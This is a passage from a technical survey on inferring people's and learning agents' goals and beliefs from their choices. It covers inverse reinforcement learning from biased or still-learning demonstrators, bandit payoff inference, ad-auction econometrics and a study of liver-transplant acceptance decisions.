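The last step is the claim that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. A realistic account of a person has to include the exact size of each bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and after thousands of years nobody has found a simple method for telling wants from mistakes. These reasons are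 plausible, and the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on them. All the results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is very short.

Observing the person in more situations does not help, because the planner can account for those as well. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob bets confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but each can explain her call when combined with a different belief about Bob's cards.

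### Assuming something about the learner

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope a few such assumptions will be enough, with data supplying the rest.

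Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, without specifying the biases in advance. They always assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. When they assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal, they first trained the network to plan optimally and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrations.

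The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were optimal and others had one of five biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. Half of them also made random errors. Shah and colleagues inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, planned the best route for the inferred rewards, and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned:

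| Approach | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume an optimal demonstrator with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The method in the last row inferred rewards that were almost useless, yet it predicted behaviour better than the version that started from an optimal planner. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the other version. Good predictions are therefore no evidence that an observer has found the right goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

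The two successful methods show that a modest assumption can be enough, but they rely on a neural network that plans only approximately. When the demonstrators made no random errors, an exact planning algorithm that wrongly assumed they were optimal inferred better rewards than either learning method, for all five biases. With random errors, the exact algorithm's score fell as low as 8.7%. The mazes also made it easier to score well, because an observer could do so by finding the best square and staying there. The assumption that the demonstrator always plans in the same way is harder to defend for a learner, whose beliefs differ from one task to the next.

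A bias that the observer knows about can even make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimist in the same example takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### What economists assume to find rewards

Researchers in dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, have worked out which assumptions are enough to infer beliefs and goals from choices. Rawat and Rust start from the fact that choice probabilities determine only the differences between the total values of actions. For a problem with ten states and two actions, they count ten independent choice probabilities but about 200 unknowns, which comprise the rewards, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs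 about where each action leads.

Economists usually assume that the agent's beliefs are correct and that the discount factor is known. They also need to know the reward for one action, called the anchor, in every state. The number of unknown rewards then equals the number of choice probabilities, so they can solve for all the rewards. In a study of people who read fiction in instalments, the researchers used quitting as the anchor. A reader who quits gets a reward of zero and has no further episodes to look forward to.

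A model with the wrong anchor gives the wrong rewards but still fits the choices perfectly. Suppose someone walks to a bakery every morning. They may want the bread, or they may enjoy each step of the walk. In general, an observer can move reward from a later state to the actions that lead there without changing the best behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that the two versions predict different behaviour when the environment changes. If the bakery closes, a person who enjoys the walk will still go.

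Some predictions hold even if the rewards are not fully identified, as with the subsidy in the example of the two doctors. Observing the same agent in a second environment can also help. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. But the agent must know what its actions do in both environments. A learner would have to relearn this in the new environment, and its early choices there would reflect its old beliefs.

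### Recovering goals despite wrong beliefs

Assuming correct beliefs is not always necessary. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study people who watch two short clips of a robot and say which they prefer. They assume that a person scores each clip as

reward collected during the clip + value the person places on where the clip ends

and that the scores determine the choice probabilities through a softmax. The second term contains the person's beliefs about what will happen next, which may be wrong. Someone who wants the robot to reach a treasure on the right may prefer a clip in which it moves to the left edge, if they believe that the robot can leave there and reappear on the right.

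The two terms can be separated because many different clips end in the same place. When two clips do, the person expects the same future after both, so only the rewards collected along the way affect the choice between them. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if scores of this form account for a person's preferences between clips, the reward term also ranks complete futures as the person would. They assume that the person's long-run preferences fit some reward function and that the person judges a clip by imagining a future in which the starting point has no lasting effect.

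In one simulation, two people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One understood the grid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. They made different choices, but the method recovered the same rewards from each. On a scale where the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1, it needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1, and fewer when all the clips ended in the same place.

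The result depends on how people score the clips. If they score each action by how far it falls short of the action they wrongly believe is best, none of the three scoring models that Marklund and Van Roy compare recovers their goals. The clips must also show outcomes so that people can see whether the robot is getting what they want. A learner in a bandit chooses before it sees the outcome, so its choice is not a judgement of that outcome. An observer could still use the method by showing the learner completed rounds and asking which it prefers.

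### What restores identification

The two doctors from earlier show how known payoffs and varied choices can help. One believes that the treatment adds 0.2 to the chance of success and values success at 5, and the other believes 0.5 and values it at 2. An observer can also offer each of them treatments whose effects are beyond doubt:

| Treatment | Doctor who believes 0.2 | Doctor who believes 0.5 |
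|---|---|---|
| Original treatment | 50% | 50% |
| Known to add 0.5 to the chance of success | 82% | 50% |
| Known to add 1 to the chance of success | 98% | 73% |

The doctor who believes 0.5 chooses the original and the 0.5 treatment equally often, which reveals the belief directly. For the other doctor, the log-odds are 1.5 for the 0.5 treatment and 4 for the certain one, so they rise by 5 per unit of probability. They reach zero, the level for the original treatment, at 0.2, which is this doctor's belief. The observer has identified both beliefs without separating value from sensitivity.

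The calculation assumes that the doctors believe the stated odds, value success equally whichever treatment achieves it, and choose by the same rule each time. If the rule could vary, Armstrong and Mindermann's objection would apply again, because each row could reflect a different planner. For Mr Smith, the observer would also need known odds on the operation itself, which is why Schmeidler and colleagues used hypothetical odds.

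The observer can also ask the learner what it believes. If the first doctor reports a belief of 0.2, and the observer knows the threshold and the sensitivity, the observer can infer the value of success from the choices. Economists have traditionally preferred to infer beliefs from choices, partly to make sure that these are the beliefs people act on. But choices can mislead in cases where asking would not. Baccelli describes a political expert who expects a candidate to win but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she would not care about any money she won on it. She will not bet on him at any odds, although she could tell the observer that she expects him to win.

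## What a learner's mistakes reveal about the true payoffs

An expert who always takes the best option shows an observer which option that is, but not how much worse the others are. If a regular customer at a restaurant always orders the soup, the fish might be nearly as good or it might be awful. A newcomer has to try the fish to find out what it's like, and how soon they give up on it is evidence of how bad it is. In 1998, Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could find an agent's reward function by watching it during learning instead of afterwards.

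### How long a learner keeps trying a worse option

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a method for bandits in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. The observer knows the learner's algorithm and sees which option the learner chooses in each round, but never sees a reward. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The observer tries to estimate each option's gap, which is how far its true payoff falls below the best option's.

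A learner that works by elimination is the easiest to read. It tries all the remaining options in turn, and permanently drops an option once its average reward falls too far behind the leader's. "Too far" means twice the margin of error, and the margin after n tries is

√(2 ln T / n)

where T is the total number of rounds. When the learner drops an option, the difference between the averages has only just reached that threshold, so the observer can take twice the margin as the estimate of the gap. With T = 10,000, an option that the learner drops after 300 tries has an estimated gap of 0.50. If the learner drops it after 1,200 tries, the estimate is 0.25.

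A learner that uses an upper confidence bound never drops an option for good, though it returns to the worse ones less and less often. Guo and colleagues estimate the gaps for such a learner in four steps:

1. Take the option the learner chose most often as the best one, and call it A.
2. For another option B, find the last time the learner chose B before going back to A.
3. Count how often the learner had chosen A and B by then, and calculate the margin of error for each.
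4. Subtract A's margin from B's. The result is the estimated gap.

This works because the learner chose B when B's average plus its margin was at least as high as A's, and went back to A when A's sum was at least as high as B's. The sums changed very little in between, so they must have been almost equal:

average of A + margin of A ≈ average of B + margin of B

Rearranging gives

average of A − average of B ≈ margin of B − margin of A

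The observer can calculate the right side from the choices alone. Suppose that by its last switch from B to A, a learner with T = 10,000 had chosen A 9,700 times and B 200 times. The margins are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for B, so the estimated gap is 0.26. If it had instead chosen A 9,100 times and B 800 times, the estimated gap would be 0.11.

The left side is the difference between the learner's averages, which are its payoff beliefs. The method therefore recovers the gap the learner believed existed, which is a good estimate of the true gap only if the learner had tried both options often enough for its averages to be nearly right.

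### The limit on the observer's precision

Guo and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this limit. They consider options that pay 0 or 1, with success rates between 1/4 and 3/4. For any such set of options and any learner, there is a second set of options for which the following holds. Whatever method the observer uses, its average error about a worse option's payoff, in at least one of the two sets, is at least

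(1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

where n is the number of times the learner can be expected to choose that option in the original set. For an option with 10 expected pulls, the bound is 1/(16 × 3.16), or about 0.02. For 1,000 pulls it is about 0.002. A hundred times as many pulls therefore make the smallest possible error ten times smaller.

Because of the factor of 1/16, the bound allows smaller errors than an observer is likely to achieve. Even someone who saw and averaged every reward from an option with a success rate of 1/2 would typically be off by about 0.12 after 10 pulls and 0.013 after 1,000. The proof uses the fact that an observer who sees only choices cannot do better than one who also sees the rewards. Guo and colleagues also prove that their estimates come close to the limit. Their error shrinks as 1/√n, apart from a factor that grows very slowly, so an observer who knows the algorithm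 loses surprisingly little by not seeing the rewards.

This precision is possible only if the learner loses reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. With two options, regret is the gap multiplied by the number of times the learner chooses the worse one, so the smallest possible error is proportional to √(gap / regret). An efficient learner makes few mistakes, so its choices provide little information about the true payoffs.

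A standard upper-confidence-bound learner is very efficient, because the number of times it chooses a worse option over T rounds grows only with ln T. Halving the observer's error takes about four times as many of those choices, which means raising T to the fourth power. For example, a record of 10,000 rounds would have to grow to 10 quadrillion. The observer's estimates eventually approach the true payoffs, but few real records are long enough to bring them much closer.

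Learners with wider margins explore more, and the true payoffs are easier to infer from their choices. Guo and colleagues simulated learners with one of two margin widths choosing between options with payoffs of 1 and 1/2. At both widths, the observer's squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the learner's regret.

One practical example is a laboratory that has used a bandit algorithm to find the charging method that makes a battery last longest. The laboratory stops testing poor methods early, but someone may later want to know how poor they were. In simulations based on real battery data, with 20 charging methods, the estimated lifetimes became more accurate as the experiment went on. It is reasonable to assume that the learner's algorithm is known here, because someone programmed it.

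This assumption is much less reasonable for people. An observer who knows the form of the margins but not their size can still compare gaps, finding for example that one option falls twice as far short of the best as another does. But if the observer knows only that the learner is efficient and tries to infer the gaps from how often it chose each option, the estimates may never become accurate, no matter how long the record is. Guo and colleagues also leave open how to interpret learners who choose partly at random, as people do.

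### What low regret reveals by itself

An observer seldom knows a person's algorithm, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can be inferred from a learner eventually doing well. They study no-regret learners, whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. Suppose the learner's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), and each option has a fixed payoff between 0 and 1.

The observer can then find a good option by copying. In each round, it predicts that the best option is the one the learner chose in the round before. The observer's losses are the same as the learner's, one round late, plus a loss of at most 1 for its first guess, when it has nothing to copy. Its total loss is therefore at most

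1 + f(T)

If the learner's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per round. With several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state and loses at most the learner's regret plus the number of states.

However, the observer can't always determine the sizes of the payoffs. Suppose a learner chooses A in every round. It has no regret if A pays 1 and B pays 0, or if both pay 0.5. The choices are the same in both cases, so the observer must make the same estimates in both. The payoff pairs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are about 0.71 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.35 away from one of them, no matter how many rounds the observer sees.

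A learner that never tries B has no regret only by luck. Guo and colleagues describe a learner that has low regret whatever the payoffs are, yet its choices still don't reveal their sizes. It chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds, then commits to the option with the best average reward. The random choices don't depend on the rewards, and the later ones show only which option had the best average. To infer the sizes of the payoffs, an observer needs a learner that tries a much worse option less often than a slightly worse one, which low regret doesn't guarantee.

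Softmax learners do behave this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a softmax learner's beliefs approach the truth, an observer can estimate the payoffs by extending the pooled fit described earlier to any number of options. The observer has to know the choice sensitivity, and can recover only the differences between payoffs unless it also knows their sum.

The observer's error comes partly from estimating the choice probabilities from a limited number of choices and partly from the learner's own early mistakes. If the learner's total error about the payoffs grows like √T, both parts of the observer's average error shrink towards zero, though the sampling part shrinks slightly more slowly. The guarantee gets weaker when the learner rarely chooses some option, because a small error in a small probability makes a large difference to its logarithm.

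Softmax learners are easy to read because they never stop making mistakes. With a fixed sensitivity, they are therefore not no-regret learners at all.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave two of the softmax cases as conjectures:

| What the observer wants | No-regret learner | Learner that converges to softmax choice |
|---|---|---|
| An option close to the best | Proved | Conjectured |
| The softmax probabilities that the true payoffs would produce | Impossible to guarantee | Conjectured |
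| The sizes of the payoffs | Impossible to guarantee | Proved |

The conjectures cover both bandits and settings with several states. The proved result about recovering payoffs also implies a guarantee about the best option. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the true payoff, the option with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 worse than the best. The conjectured guarantee would be stronger, since it would not weaken when the learner rarely chooses some option.

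### Inferring what a click is worth to an advertiser

Low regret can reveal the size of a payoff if the observer already knows most of what each option yields. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) uses this to study advertisers on a search engine. Each time someone searches, the advertisers' bids determine which ads appear and in what order. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine's records show the bids but not what a click is worth to each advertiser.

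Economists usually infer what a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming that every bid is already the best response to the other advertisers' bids. Nekipelov and colleagues consider that unrealistic in a market where advertisers launch new campaigns every day. They assume only that an advertiser's bids did nearly as well over the whole period as any fixed bid would have.

Because the observer knows the rules and everyone's bids, it can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have brought and what they would have cost. Suppose an advertiser has no regret about its bid. If a higher bid would have brought 10 more clicks an hour for an extra $20, a click is worth at most $2 to the advertiser. If a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks an hour and saved $12, a click is worth at least $1.20. If the observer allows for regret of up to $2 an hour, the range widens to between $1.00 and $2.20.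 Each alternative bid gives another limit.

In general, if a different bid would have changed the number of clicks by ΔP and the cost by ΔC, then a value per click of v and a regret of ε fit the record if

v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

for every possible bid. Nekipelov and colleagues call the pairs of v and ε that pass this test the rationalizable set. To get a single estimate, they take the value for which the advertiser's regret is smallest relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned.

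The observer has to find only one number here, the value of a click, so the impossibility result for no-regret learners does not apply. The costs are in dollars, so they also fix the scale, much as treatments with known effects did for the two doctors.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Bing, all in the same industry. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, so algorithms were probably setting the bids. Each account had many listings, or individual ads with their own bids. In a typical account, bids averaged about 60% of the inferred value of a click.

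For almost 30% of the listings, some value made the regret nearly zero or negative. Negative regret means that the changing bids did better than any fixed bid would have. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret this as bidders having settled on a good bid for the first group of listings and still learning for the others. In one account they plot, bids tended to be a smaller share of the inferred value for listings with more regret, but the relationship was weak.

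Nobody knew what a click was worth to these advertisers, so the 60% cannot be checked. Choosing the value with the smallest regret also favors the advertiser, because it assumes that the bids were as sensible as they could have been. And the method assumes that the value of a click stayed constant during the week, so a listing could show high regret because that value changed.

Later work varies the assumptions. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies a simpler version to bidders in an experiment, trying every value from 1 to 60 and keeping the one with the least total regret. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the approach from a single unknown value to several. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) instead models the bidders' learning algorithm directly, so its method does not depend on the auction format, but the observer has to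 assume more about how the bidders learn.

### Helping someone who is still learning

An observer may want to infer payoffs to help the learner. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that pulls a bandit's arms for a person. In each round the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another one. The person sees the reward, but the robot sees only the person's request.

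If the person already knows the best arm and sometimes slips, the robot can pull the arm the person has requested most often. This can fail badly with a greedy learner. Once both settle on a poor arm, the robot keeps pulling it, the person sees no rewards from the other arms, and neither ever switches. A better robot pulls every arm from time to time, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise follows the person's most frequent request. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this robot eventually pulls the best arm almost all the time, as long as the person most often requests the arm with the best average so far.

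They also simulated five ways of learning, in games with four arms and 50 rounds, and trained a neural network to act as the robot for each one. The table includes a score for how well an observer who knew the person's strategy could infer the true payoffs from five choices. The score is the logarithm of the probability density that the observer gives to the true payoffs. An observer who had seen no choices would score 0.

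| Person's strategy | Score after five choices | Reward gained if the robot knows the strategy | Reward gained if the robot assumes the person already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | 0.49 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Upper confidence bound with softmax noise | 0.03 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
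| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | +0.60 | −0.19 |

Win-stay-lose-shift reveals the most about the payoffs, since each request shows whether the last pull gave a reward. Learners using it with the robot's help had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. The Gittins index, the optimal strategy when later rewards count for slightly less, also reveals a lot, but it leaves the robot little to improve. Learners using it did slightly worse with the robot's help because training found only an approximately optimal robot.

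Thompson sampling reveals little in five choices because it is so random. Across 12 strategies, some of them more or less random versions of others, the more a person's first five choices revealed about which arm was best, the lower the regret with the robot's help (a correlation of −0.82). Identifying the best of four arms takes two bits of information, and Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that misidentifies the best arm at most 10% of the time must get at least 0.8 bits from the person's choices.

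The last column shows that when the robot ignored learning, the person did worse than with no help in four of the five cases. Ignoring learning also hurt the observer's estimates. For three of the strategies, the score after five choices was negative, so the observer would have done better to ignore the choices. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm, although a robot trained for the mostly greedy learner improved results for all the strategies except the Gittins index. The experiments had no human participants, so they cannot show which of these learners a real person resembles.

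### Inferring rewards from changes in policy

In settings with several states, researchers have instead looked at how the learner's whole policy changes from one update to the next. An observer that knows the update rule can search for the reward that would have caused that change. Three groups have developed versions of this idea and tested them on simulated learners.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the learner updates its policy by soft policy improvement. The learner calculates the Q value of each action, assuming it will follow its old policy afterwards, and its new policy is a softmax of these values. An observer can therefore recover the Q values, up to a constant for each state, by taking the logarithm of the new policy. The observer also knows the old policy and the dynamics, so it can subtract the part of Q that comes from later rewards,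 which leaves the reward for each action. The recovered rewards may assign some reward to different steps than the true ones do, but the best behaviour is the same.

The method can produce optimal behavior from two poor policies. In a small grid world, a learner began with a random policy that scored −19.7, and after one update its policy scored 0.72. Jacq and colleagues inferred a reward from these two policies, and an agent that optimized the inferred reward scored 5.68, the best possible score.

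In that test, the observer knew both policies exactly and the learner followed the assumed rule. Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer only samples of 1,000 actions after each update, told it the wrong choice sensitivity, and tried learners with other rules:

| How the learner updates | Learner's best score | Score from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
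| Soft value iteration, a related method | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps between a random policy and the best one | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The inferred reward was still useful in every case. With Q-learning, which adjusts its estimates a little after each action, the observer did slightly worse than the learner it had watched, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

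A further problem is that soft policy improvement always makes the policy better, whereas real learners sometimes get worse. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume instead that the learner adjusts the parameters of its policy in the direction that increases expected reward fastest:

new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × gradient of expected reward

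Such a step can overshoot and make the policy worse. Ramponi and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of terrain the learner is on. The gradient is then a weighted sum with the same weights, so the observer can find them by ordinary least squares. A single update was enough when the observer had accurate gradients, but it needed several when the gradients were noisy. Their error bound includes a term that more updates cannot remove, although it made little difference in their simulations.

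In a grid world with four kinds of learner, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the reward weights for all four, including those that did not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one learner that did follow the gradient, and needed more updates for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues also got better results on a simulated hopping robot, but the comparison was uneven because they gave their own method a few features suited to the task, while the rival method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

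Choosing those features is difficult when the observer doesn't know what the learner cares about. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, keep the gradient rule but represent the reward with a neural network. They assume the learning rate is small and known to the observer. The policy then changes slowly, so the observer can treat each group of 15 consecutive attempts at the task as coming from one policy. The observer fits a copy of the learner's policy to each group and infers the reward from the differences between successive copies.

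On a 7-by-7 grid, an agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the original learner. The first 750 of the 5,000 attempts were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. Estimates were least certain for squares the learner rarely visited.

If the learner changes quickly, each group of attempts mixes different policies, and the copies can be worse than those based on a single attempt. The observer must also guess the structure of the learner's network. The original had 16 hidden units, and copies with 8 or 24 worked just as well, but with 32 the average reward fell to 46.9.

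## Perceived effects: inference when outcomes are recorded

In the methods described so far, the observer assumes something about how the learner learns, such as its algorithm, its update rule or a limit on its regret. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar instead estimate the update rule from the record. They can attempt this because their record includes what happened after each decision, so an observer can see how choices change after good and bad results.

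### True and perceived effects

Their method describes decisions in terms of potential outcomes, which statisticians use to define the effect of a treatment. A clinician with a liver on offer can accept it (action 1) or decline it (action 0). The patient has a potential outcome for each action, Y(1) and Y(0), which in this case is how long they would survive. For patients and livers with features x, the true effect of accepting is

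average Y(1) given x − average Y(0) given x

The perceived effect is the same difference, but with the clinician's expectations in place of the true averages.

Suppose a certain type of patient lives 6 years with the liver and 2 years without it, so the true effect is 4 years. The clinician expects 3 years with it and 4 without. The perceived effect is −1 year, so the clinician declines, and the patient lives 2 years. The clinician can learn from this that declining is worse than expected, but never finds out how long the patient would have lived with the transplant. If the clinician's estimate for declining falls from 4 years to 2, the perceived effect becomes +1 year. The clinician will then accept a similar offer, but still underestimate its benefit by 3 years.

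Chan and colleagues allow that the clinician's model of the world may be too simple to be correct, in which case more experience may never close the remaining gap.

### Three assumptions about the clinician

*Mutual observability* is the assumption that the record contains everything the clinician knew when deciding, and nothing else. The liver data list 34 variables, including the patient's blood tests and the donor's age and cause of death. The list omits the donor's size and biopsy results, both of which can lead surgeons to decline a liver. It also includes the time between removing the liver and transplanting it, which nobody can know when the offer arrives. The assumption therefore fails for these data, though they don't show how much this matters.

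*Perceived optimality* means that the clinician tends to take the action they expect to give the best outcome. The choice can be partly random, as long as a larger perceived effect makes acceptance more likely. Because the model's outcome is only the patient's survival time, well-meaning clinicians can violate this assumption, although Chan and colleagues think only a malicious doctor would. Clinicians decide together with patients, who may care more about how they live than how long. A hospital might also turn down a risky liver to protect its survival statistics. The assumption also rules out exploration. To allow for it, Chan and colleagues suggest that future versions could count the information an action is expected to provide as part of the outcome.

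*Continual adaptation* means that the clinician may, but need not, change strategy with experience. It is the only one of the three that makes the model more general than ordinary imitation learning.

### From memory to choice

The model treats the learner as carrying a memory, which is a list of numbers that summarizes its experience so far. Each round has four steps:

1. A neural network takes the previous memory and the previous round's context, action and outcome, and produces a probability distribution for the new memory.
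2. A second network turns the memory into a set of weights for each action, with one weight for each feature of the case.
3. The perceived payoff of each action is the sum of its weights multiplied by the features. The perceived effect is the difference between the two payoffs.
4. The perceived effect determines the probability of accepting through the same soft threshold as in the earlier example of the doctor, with a sensitivity a and a threshold b that the model estimates.

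Suppose the two features are the patient's severity and the donor's age, both on a standard scale, and an offer scores 1.5 on severity and 0.5 on age. If the weights for accepting are 0.8 and −0.4, and those for declining are zero, the perceived effect is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the log-odds are 2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 1, and the clinician accepts with probability 0.73. If later experience lowers the weight on severity to 0.6, the perceived effect of the same offer falls to 0.7 and the probability of accepting it to 0.60.

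Chan and colleagues think that adding up weighted features, though a crude model of most things, suits a person's reasoning. They doubt that doctors consider complicated interactions between features, and point out that clinical guidelines often consist of simple cutoffs. The weights can change after every case, so the model can still represent complicated behavior over time.

The memory never includes the current case. If it did, the network could fit new weights to each offer. It might give severity a weight of 0.8 for one patient and −3 for the next, which would predict the decisions well without describing anything the clinician believed. Because the network sets the weights before the offer arrives, they have to work for any offer, as a general opinion would.

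Since choices reveal only the difference between the payoffs, the model sets the weights for declining to zero. The estimated weights therefore describe the perceived effect of accepting rather than the expected survival under either action. If a clinician comes to think that declining is worse for very sick patients, the model represents this as a higher weight on severity for accepting. The overall scale remains undetermined, as in the earlier doctor example.

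### Fitting a memory that nobody observes

To fit the model, the observer looks for networks that make the recorded choices probable. Computing that probability exactly is impossible because it requires averaging over every sequence of memories the learner could have had. Chan and colleagues instead use variational inference, a standard workaround. They train an additional network to estimate the memory in each round from the earlier memory and the rest of the record, including later rounds. Later rounds help because a clinician who accepts ten similar livers in a row probably favored them from the start.

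Each training step draws a sequence of memories from these guesses and adjusts all the networks to increase

(how well the memories predict the choices) − (how far the guesses are from what the past alone would predict)

The second term is needed because the additional network also receives the choice that the memory is supposed to explain. Without this penalty, the network could store that choice in the memory, and the model could reproduce it perfectly. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log probability of the recorded choices, so increasing it fits the model without calculating that probability.

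### What a learned update rule allows

Many models of behavior assume that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a stable world, a Bayesian learner's final belief doesn't depend on the order of the evidence. With the counting rule from the first section, five successes and five failures lead to a belief of 0.5 if either set comes first. But a learner who starts at 0.5 and always moves 30% of the way towards the latest result ends at 0.15 if the successes come first and at 0.85 if the failures do.

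People may also react more strongly to bad results than to good ones. Suppose a learner moves 40% of the way towards each failure but only 10% of the way towards each success. If an option succeeds half the time, the learner's belief will hover around 0.2, and more experience won't correct it. A Bayesian's belief would approach 0.5 given the same results.

The memory network can represent either habit because it doesn't require the learner to use evidence correctly. But an observer who finds such a habit can't assume it is a mistake. A Bayesian who expected success rates to drift, for instance because surgical techniques are improving, would also give extra weight to recent results.

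This flexibility requires estimating a great many numbers, while a fixed rule such as "move 30% of the way" has only one. Chan and colleagues warn that their method works best with abundant data and can otherwise overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the record. The estimated rule is also spread across the parameters of a network, so the observer can't read it directly and has to feed in different outcomes to see how the predicted choices change.

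### A test with known beliefs

Nobody knows what the clinicians really believed, so Chan and colleagues also tested the model on simulated learners. Each learner faced cases with five features and had to choose between two actions, whose true payoffs were weighted sums of those features. It started with its own random weights and chose by the soft threshold rule. After each outcome, it changed each weight for the chosen action by

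−(learning rate) × (predicted outcome − actual outcome) × (feature)

This extends the earlier learning-rate rule to beliefs that depend on several features. If the learner predicts 2, gets 1, and has a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on a feature with value 1.5 falls by 0.15.

With 10,000 simulated records of 50 rounds each, the model correctly identified which action the learner thought was better 99% of the time. An estimate of the true effect, which did not account for the learner's beliefs, was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the example to make existing approaches fail.

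The 99% result is the best evidence that the method can recover beliefs, because it comes from the only test that compares inferred beliefs with the learner's actual ones. The test checks only which action the learner preferred, not how strongly. The simulated learners also fitted the model unusually well, since they formed beliefs as weighted sums, chose by the assumed rule and knew exactly what was in the record.

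### Liver offers after 2002

The real data come from the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that runs the American transplant waiting list. Far more patients need livers than there are donors, yet clinicians turn down a large proportion of offers. After removing incomplete entries, Chan and colleagues had around 500,000 records from 31 transplant centres. They studied how beliefs changed at one centre, which had 114,314 records.

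One of the variables is the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, introduced in 2002, which rates how sick a patient is overall. Chan and colleagues plotted the estimated weights at two-year intervals. MELD was the most important consideration when it was introduced, but its weight then declined and the policy stabilized. Chan and colleagues suggest that clinicians became reluctant to rely on a single score, and that some declined offers even for very sick patients in the hope of a better match. They cite Lai, Feng and Roberts (2012), who found that 84% of patients who died while waiting had a MELD score of at least 15 and had previously declined at least one offer.

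That figure shows that sick patients often passed up livers, but not that this became more common. The early importance of MELD is more reassuring, because the model detected a documented change although the date was not among its variables. The later decline is less clearly a change of belief. MELD was originally calculated from three blood tests (bilirubin, creatinine and a measure of clotting), and the data list all three alongside the score. If the model used them all, some of the weight could have moved from the score to the tests while the clinicians' view of sick patients stayed the same.

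The data also identify centres, not individual clinicians, so a centre's weights can change because a senior surgeon retires, even if nobody there has changed their mind. Chan and colleagues describe their results as a centre's general policy and note that the method would work equally well for an individual clinician if the data were available.

After the centre declined an offer, the estimated boundary between accepting and declining moved further if the outcome was bad than if it was good, making the centre less likely to decline the next offer. One would expect this of clinicians who regret having declined, like the one in the example who had overestimated survival without a transplant.

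The timing makes this explanation harder to accept. The model updates the memory with each outcome before the next offer in the record. Even if the 114,314 records covered 20 years, the centre would have received about 16 offers a day, so hardly any patient's survival could be known before the next offer arrived. Chan and colleagues regard early deaths as the strongest signal, but even a death after a week would follow about a hundred further offers.

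A shift could still appear in the fitted model for other reasons. For example, when the centre's patients are sicker, deaths after declined offers might be more common, and the centre might accept more livers anyway. A simpler check would be to compare the centre's acceptance rate in the weeks after clinicians heard of a death with its rate at other times.

### How well the model predicts decisions

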